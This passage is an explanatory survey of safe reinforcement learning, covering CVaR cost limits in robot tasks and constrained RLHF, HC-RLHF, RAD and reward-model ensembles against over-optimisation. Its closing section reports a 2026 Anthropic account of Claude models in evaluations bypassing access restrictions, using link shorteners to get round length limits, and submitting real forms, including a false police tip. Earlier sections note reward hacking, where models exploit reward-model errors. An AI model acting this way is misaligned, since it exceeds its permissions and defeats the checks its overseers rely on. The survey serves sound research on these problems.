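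Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found significant violations by WCSAC on two tasks, a car driving in a circle and a robot running under a speed limit. Keswani and colleagues tested the 2023 version of WCSAC on the same tasks and measured average costs of 15.8 and 0, both within the limit of 25. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues tested the version that assumes a normal distribution.

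Keswani and colleagues also identify a weakness in step 4. If the critic underestimates the risk early in training, the penalty stays too low. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, updates the multiplier from the CVaR of recent real runs and adds noise when training its reward estimates. They compared it with five other methods on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 30 test runs per policy. The table gives results for the methods built on SAC. In the two navigation tasks, a simulated car and a simulated point robot have to reach goals.

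| Method | Tasks with average cost within 25 | Car: return | Car: cost | Point robot: return | Point robot: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier | 6 of 10 | 11.9 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| SAC with a PID multiplier | 7 of 10 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 14.9 | 36.4 |
| WCSAC | 9 of 10 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| SL-SAC | 10 of 10 | 22.2 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 16.9 |

WCSAC kept its average cost far below the limit on both navigation tasks but earned at most half of SL-SAC's return. SL-SAC stayed within the limit on every task, but on the point robot's task it earned less than SAC with an ordinary multiplier, which also stayed within the limit. The table reports average costs, so it doesn't show whether either CVaR method controlled its worst runs.

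In a separate test, Keswani and colleagues varied the share of worst runs that SL-SAC's limit covers, from 100%, which is equivalent to limiting the mean, down to 20%. Covering a smaller share reduced the average cost and left the return competitive. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1 collisions or similar events per run, WCSAC and SL-SAC did better than the other methods, but every method exceeded the limit, which Keswani and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the traffic.

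### Limiting the worst step of a run

A CVaR limit on total cost still allows one very bad step in an otherwise harmless run. Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (ASCPO), by Zhao and colleagues, limits the highest cost of any single step.

Standard algorithms work with sums, not maxima, so ASCPO turns the maximum into a sum. It records the highest cost so far and charges the agent only for increases. If the costs of four steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the charges are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5, the highest cost. The method then requires

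E + kV ≤ w

where E and V are the mean and variance of this highest cost over many runs, w is the threshold and k is a number that the designer chooses. Each update resembles one in Constrained Policy Optimization, with a trust region and a recovery step.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the highest cost stays within E + kV, where E is its mean and V its variance, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(k²V + 1). This is Cantelli's inequality with kV as the distance from the mean. Because they multiply k by the variance rather than the standard deviation, the guarantee gets weaker as the variance falls. With k = 3 and a variance of 1, at most 10% of runs can exceed the threshold. With a variance of 0.01, the limit rises to 92%. The actual rate can also be high. If the highest cost follows a normal distribution with that variance and E + kV equals the threshold, 38% of runs exceed it. Using the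 standard deviation would keep the limit at 10% for any variance.

The proof needs no model of the system, but it assumes that every policy's variance is at least some positive minimum. A policy with the same highest cost in every run has zero variance, so it violates this assumption. The working version also replaces several terms of the theory with hand-set numbers and averages, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

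Zhao and colleagues tested ASCPO against eleven other algorithms, including two that limit CVaR, on 19 simulated tasks with seven kinds of robot and a cost limit of zero. ASCPO brought the average cost close to zero, but they report that the CVaR methods could not do this. In four tasks where they examined individual runs, ASCPO had the lowest average cost and also limited the highest costs. It used less than 1% more computing resources than the baseline. On a drone task, another algorithm violated the constraint a smaller share of the time, but its reward rose slowly and unevenly.

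ASCPO also had by far the best overall score, but that score strongly favours low costs. It is the average of three ratios that compare an algorithm with an unconstrained learner: the share of the reward it keeps, and how many times lower its cost per run and its cost per step are. An algorithm that keeps half of the reward and cuts the cost per run to a hundredth and the cost per step to a tenth scores about 37, while one that keeps all of the reward and cuts both costs to a tenth scores 7.

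### Estimating rare costs

When a CVaR limit covers a smaller share of runs, there are fewer runs to estimate it from. In 1,000 runs, the worst 10% are 100 runs and the worst 0.1% are a single run. According to extreme value theory, costs above a high enough level approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. An algorithm can therefore use more of the data by fitting one of these curves to moderately bad runs and extrapolating to the worst ones.

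Gao and colleagues' EVO algorithm fits this curve to the runs whose cost is above average, then adds a high quantile of the excess to the expected cost. The sum must stay within the limit. For example, if the fitted curve has a scale of 5 and a shape of 0.2, the 90th percentile of the excess is 14.6, so under a limit of 25 the average cost can be at most 10.4.

Gao and colleagues trained EVO for 10 million steps with six seeds. On tasks where the first policy was within the limit, EVO's average cost never exceeded it during training. On navigation tasks, where the first policy was over the limit, the cost quickly fell below it and stayed there. EVO's returns were comparable to those of Constrained Policy Optimization, which broke the limit on the point robot's task. Gao and colleagues describe EVO's results as zero violation, but their curves show average costs, so single runs may have exceeded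 the limit. The average is also a low point from which to start applying a theory about extremes, and they acknowledge that the fit can fail when extreme costs are close to normal ones.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, apply the same theory to protecting a financial position against rare, extreme market movements. Under normal conditions, their policies behaved much like policies trained on the ordinary CVaR estimate. In extreme scenarios, their policies lost less, regardless of training sample size.

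### Combining a cost limit with model uncertainty

CVaR accounts for variance in outcomes but not for uncertainty in predictions, so an agent can meet a CVaR limit by relying on predictions based on little data. One remedy is to add a penalty for that uncertainty. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five critics, each on a random 80% of the data, to predict the cost of each action. It limits the mean cost with a PID multiplier and penalizes disagreement between the critics.

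The penalty comes from a formula for pricing financial options, but it reduces to a constant times the standard deviation of the five critics' predictions. With the paper's settings the constant is about 0.002, so the critics must disagree a great deal before the penalty has much effect on an update. The multiplier on mean cost also scales the penalty. While the multiplier is zero, the agent ignores disagreement and can move into unfamiliar states as long as the predicted average cost is low.

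Hou, Chen and Rui compared BCPPO with six other methods, including WCSAC, in 175 runs over five tasks, using an artificial cost that added occasional spikes. No other method had both a higher return and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task, and on one task BCPPO was at least as good as every other method on both. The first result is modest, since any method with the highest return or the lowest CVaR on a task meets that standard there. They state that the penalty does not guarantee safety.

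### When the worst runs stay over the limit

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether algorithms with a limit on mean cost also control their worst runs. They ran the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 test runs each, with a limit of 25. The table shows the results for the point robot's navigation task.

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
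| SAC with a multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only Constrained Policy Optimization kept its mean cost within the limit, and its worst runs still had costs more than five times the limit. On two harder navigation tasks, the worst runs had costs 10 to 18 times the limit. In Keswani and colleagues' tests on the point robot's task, SAC with a multiplier had a mean cost of 20 and a return of 15, so results depend heavily on the set-up.

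Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways to tighten the constraint on the point robot's task:

- **A gate.** The agent pursues reward only in states from which it expects to stay safe.
- **A visible budget.** The state includes how much of the cost budget remains.
- **A multiplier that follows the worst runs.** It reacts either to the CVaR of the last ten runs or to their mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With ten runs, the worst 10% is a single run.
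- **A critic that learns the quantiles of the cost.** The actor's penalty depends on the highest ones.

None of the 17 policies measured this way brought the worst runs within the limit. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. Each setting had only one training run, but the two methods repeated on a second navigation task failed there too.

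In tasks where a robot must move fast without breaking a speed limit, the worst runs were much easier to control. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, adapts a method from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It penalises CVaR when it trains the policy. When it collects data, it uses the disagreement between its critics to shift towards actions that might have high reward and low cost. This draws the agent to uncertain actions during training, whereas a predictive-variance limit steers it away from them.

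With three seeds per task, OQ-SAC kept the average cost of the worst 10% of runs (the CVaR) within 25 on every seed for three of four robots. On the fourth robot, it did so on four of five seeds. On a simulated two-legged running robot, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 and no cost, while SAC with a multiplier had a return of 3,255 and a CVaR of 597. WCSAC met the CVaR limit for two of the four robots.

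The CVaR penalty was not essential to this success. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised only the mean cost also kept its worst runs within the limit on the two robots where Tetteh and Fleming tested it. So did ordinary multiplier methods trained with a mean-cost target below 25, although that comparison used a single seed. A designer can therefore sometimes control the worst runs by tightening a limit on the mean cost.

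Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst runs can be controlled when the agent can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. On the running robot, all of OQ-SAC's test runs stayed within the limit. On a navigation task with buttons to press, only 7% of runs were both safe and high-return. Methods succeeded only on speed-limit tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the result.

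They also varied the number of hazards in the point robot's task, using one seed and the same OQ-SAC settings. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, but the CVaR was 41, 82 and 177, all above the limit of 25. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the CVaR reached 397.

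## Cost limits and uncertainty penalties in language-model training

Developers who want to limit harmful answers from a language model have to learn the cost from human judgements, as they do the reward, because harm in text can't be counted exactly the way a simulator counts a robot's collisions. Some then limit the learned cost. Others train several reward models and penalise differences between their scores, which are a form of predictive variance.

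### Training on a learned reward

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the run ends there, so the reward and the return are the same number. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate examples of good responses. The result is the *reference model*.
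2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which one people prefer. The predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^(−difference)), so a response that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

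Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the model from moving too far from the reference. Constrained Policy Optimization uses the same divergence for its trust region.

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer would be more helpful, but a refusal would be safer. People asked to pick the better response overall must decide for themselves how much each quality counts.

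### Separate scores for help and harm

In Safe RLHF, people first check each response against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

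The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels train a *cost model*, C(x, y). The labels fix the zero point, so the model predicts that a response is harmful if its cost is positive and harmless if its cost is negative. A cost of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a person would label the response harmful.

Dai and colleagues first wrote down the constraint they wanted:

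C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The designer chooses d, and a larger value demands a lower average cost. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added them to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also preferred the final model's responses to the original's, by margins that correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

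Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier did better than fixed penalties. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than Safe RLHF on both.

These figures are for a small model from 2023, tested on prompts drawn partly from the researchers' own attacks. The cost model correctly classified 96% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. Because the language model trains against the cost model, it can lower its measured cost by producing harmful responses that the cost model fails to detect.

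### What a limit on the average allows

In most of the robot tasks, costs are never negative and a safe step adds nothing to the total. In Safe RLHF, a harmless response has a negative cost and can offset a harmful one. If nine responses have a cost of −5 each and the tenth has a cost of +45, the average is 0 and the model meets a limit of 0. Markov's inequality, which uses the average cost to limit how many runs can be bad, does not apply here because it requires costs that are never negative.

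If a cost limit applies only to the average over prompts, a model could offset harmful answers by being needlessly cautious on easy prompts. Suppose it refuses a harmless gardening question, for a cost of −10, and gives dangerous advice on another question, for a cost of +10. The average is 0, although one answer is useless and the other harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead applies the limit to each prompt and penalises only the violations. The refusal would then count as 0 and the advice as 10, so the refusal could no longer offset the advice.

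### More confidence about the average

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a sample of responses, and the sample may be unusually good. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It has two steps:

1. During training, the mean cost plus K times the standard deviation of the cost must stay at or below a threshold τ.
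2. The finished model answers a set of prompts that it did not train on. If a statistical upper bound on its average cost is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

The margin in the first step covers uncertainty about the mean, although it resembles a limit on outcome variance. K shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of responses in the sample, so with enough data the margin almost disappears, however much the responses vary.

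The second step tests whether a model's average cost is below the limit with high confidence. The constraint requires nothing more, so a model can pass even if many of its responses are harmful. Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 0 and the permitted error is 10%. With 100 test responses, the upper bound on the average is about +0.8 and the model fails. With 4,000, the bound is about −0.3 and the same model passes. If its costs follow a normal distribution, 48% of its responses are still harmful according to the cost model.

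Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with a permitted failure rate of 10%, and no trial produced an unsafe model. A method that failed 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials do not show whether the test would stop an unsafe model. In a second experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter model, they ran each method once at each of five thresholds between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts, it judged HC-RLHF less harmful than Safe RLHF on 46 and more harmful on 29.

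The proof assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase a request to get past the model's defences. The proof also counts "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome. That holds if the developer deploys nothing, but falling back on the base model may be less safe. Alpaca-7B, the starting point for Safe RLHF, gave harmful answers to more than half of the evaluation prompts.

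### Limiting the whole distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, go further and compare the new model's entire distribution of costs with the reference model's. Their method, RAD, sorts each model's responses from least to most costly and compares the costs at each rank. The constraint is

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

A share q of the responses have a cost of at most Q(q), so Q(0.9) separates the worst tenth from the rest. The weights w(q) set how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights cover all of it, while putting all the weight on the worst responses gives a constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst cases. The threshold κ is the improvement the designer requires.

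The choice of weights matters because the formula counts decreases in cost but ignores increases. Suppose all ten of the reference model's responses cost 0, while the new model gives nine responses with a cost of −20 and one with a cost of +100. With equal weights, the improvement is 18, which exceeds a κ of 10, although the average cost has fallen by only 8 and the worst response is far more harmful than before. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the improvement is 0 and the model fails the constraint. The chosen risk measure is therefore guaranteed to fall by κ only if the new model is also no worse than the reference at every rank with nonzero weight. Chittepu and colleagues say that training typically comes close to meeting this condition, but the constraint does not enforce it.

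They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several sets of weights, using three random seeds for each. The cost model scored the responses to one set of prompts. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a separate collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| Model | Responses that the cost model judged safe | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful than Safe RLHF |
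|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, weight around one high quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, weights that rise exponentially | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but its worst responses had lower costs and more of its responses were safe. A developer choosing the model with the lower average cost would have picked Safe RLHF, which gave more unsafe responses.

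The same cost model was used to train the language models and to score them in the first column of results, so those scores cannot reveal the cost model's mistakes. HarmBench avoids this problem, but the CVaR version's lead there was about 4 percentage points, and its results varied by 7 to 8 points between seeds. According to the reward model, the CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the version with exponential weights was about as helpful.

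Other successors apply the trade-off differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents a method that balances reward against cost while the language model writes its response, without changing the model's weights. It also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that addresses the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

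HC-RLHF and RAD both assume that the cost model's scores are correct. A stricter limit on those scores protects against harmful responses that the cost model detects, but not against those it misses. Estimates of the cost model's uncertainty could help with the missed responses, and researchers have developed such estimates mainly for reward models.

### Several reward models

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some responses too high. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, so it finds those errors. At first, the learned reward and the true quality of the responses rise together. After enough training, the learned reward keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

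One remedy is to train an ensemble of k reward models on the same comparisons and use their disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores r₁ to r_k:

- **Mean:** r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the k scores
- **Mean minus a multiple of the variance:** r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The third formula is a penalty on predictive variance, much like MOPO's penalty on disagreement between models of a robot. A designer could instead exclude every response whose variance is above a limit v, which would be the language-model version of the variance rule. Take four reward models, λ = 0.5 and v = 1:

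| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Rule with v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and plain | 1.8, 2.2, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 1.98 | allows |
| B: padded with repetition | 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.5 | 6.75 | 1.0 | −0.88 | excludes |
| C: confident and wrong | 4.8, 5.2, 4.8, 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 4.8 | 4.98 | allows |

One faulty model is enough to give B a higher mean score than A. A ranks above B under both the worst-case score and the variance penalty, and the exclusion rule removes B.

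Comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. If one model's scores are all 3 points higher than the others', the models have the same preferences but the variance in the formula is larger. Designers therefore have to put the models on a common scale before comparing them. λ also has to change whenever the scale does, as with the variance of a return.

To test these formulas, researchers need to know the true quality of many thousands of responses. The 2023 paper used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the training comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the smaller models, both by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest.

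With best-of-n sampling, the worst-case score and the variance penalty practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved the gold score by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, both methods always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. The results held when the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels. These experiments show that disagreement between reward models reveals errors that differ from one model to the next. Errors from label noise are largely of this kind because the noise is random.

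Using several reward models also takes more memory and computing time than using one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes a way to estimate uncertainty that needs less of both and works with a single trained reward model.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Response C in the table is wrong, but it has the highest score under all three formulas, and the exclusion rule allows it. If the people who compared responses tended to prefer a confident tone, every reward model trained on their choices will learn that preference, and the models will give similar scores. The worst-case score works only if at least one model does not overrate the response. Here all four do, and training forty models on the same comparisons would not help.

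In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues tested how well ensembles of reward models prevent language models from exploiting reward errors. Reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data gave very different scores during optimisation, so an ensemble could make use of their disagreement. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and they generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in the last stage of training. Even the more varied ensembles did not completely stop models from exploiting reward errors, because in some cases all the members made similar errors.

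The KL penalty has a related weakness. It keeps the model close to the reference model, much as a limit on predictive variance keeps a robot close to its data, so it protects people only if the reference model behaves well. In the RAD experiments, the cost model classified 45% of the reference model's responses as unsafe.

A variance penalty on the reward also does not measure harm. Four reward models trained for helpfulness may all give a high score to clear instructions for making a weapon, with almost no variance. Penalizing that response requires a cost model or a reward that includes harm. To guard against both problems, a designer could train several cost models and limit the mean cost plus a penalty for their disagreement, as BCPPO does in simulated control tasks.

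### Agents on live systems

All these experiments score a piece of text, but language models now also act on real websites, where a trial can have lasting effects. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and got around access restrictions. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. The published accounts mention no numerical safety function for the harm and no pessimistic estimate used to approve each action in advance. Instructions mostly took the place of a safety function, and they had gaps. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model that sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police had instructions not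 to log in or share personal information, but none against submitting forms. Some web-access tools had a numerical threshold, a length limit meant to block attacks, but several models got around it with link-shortening services. The nearest thing to a safe seed was a practice copy of a government form, and one model submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic is also removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions.
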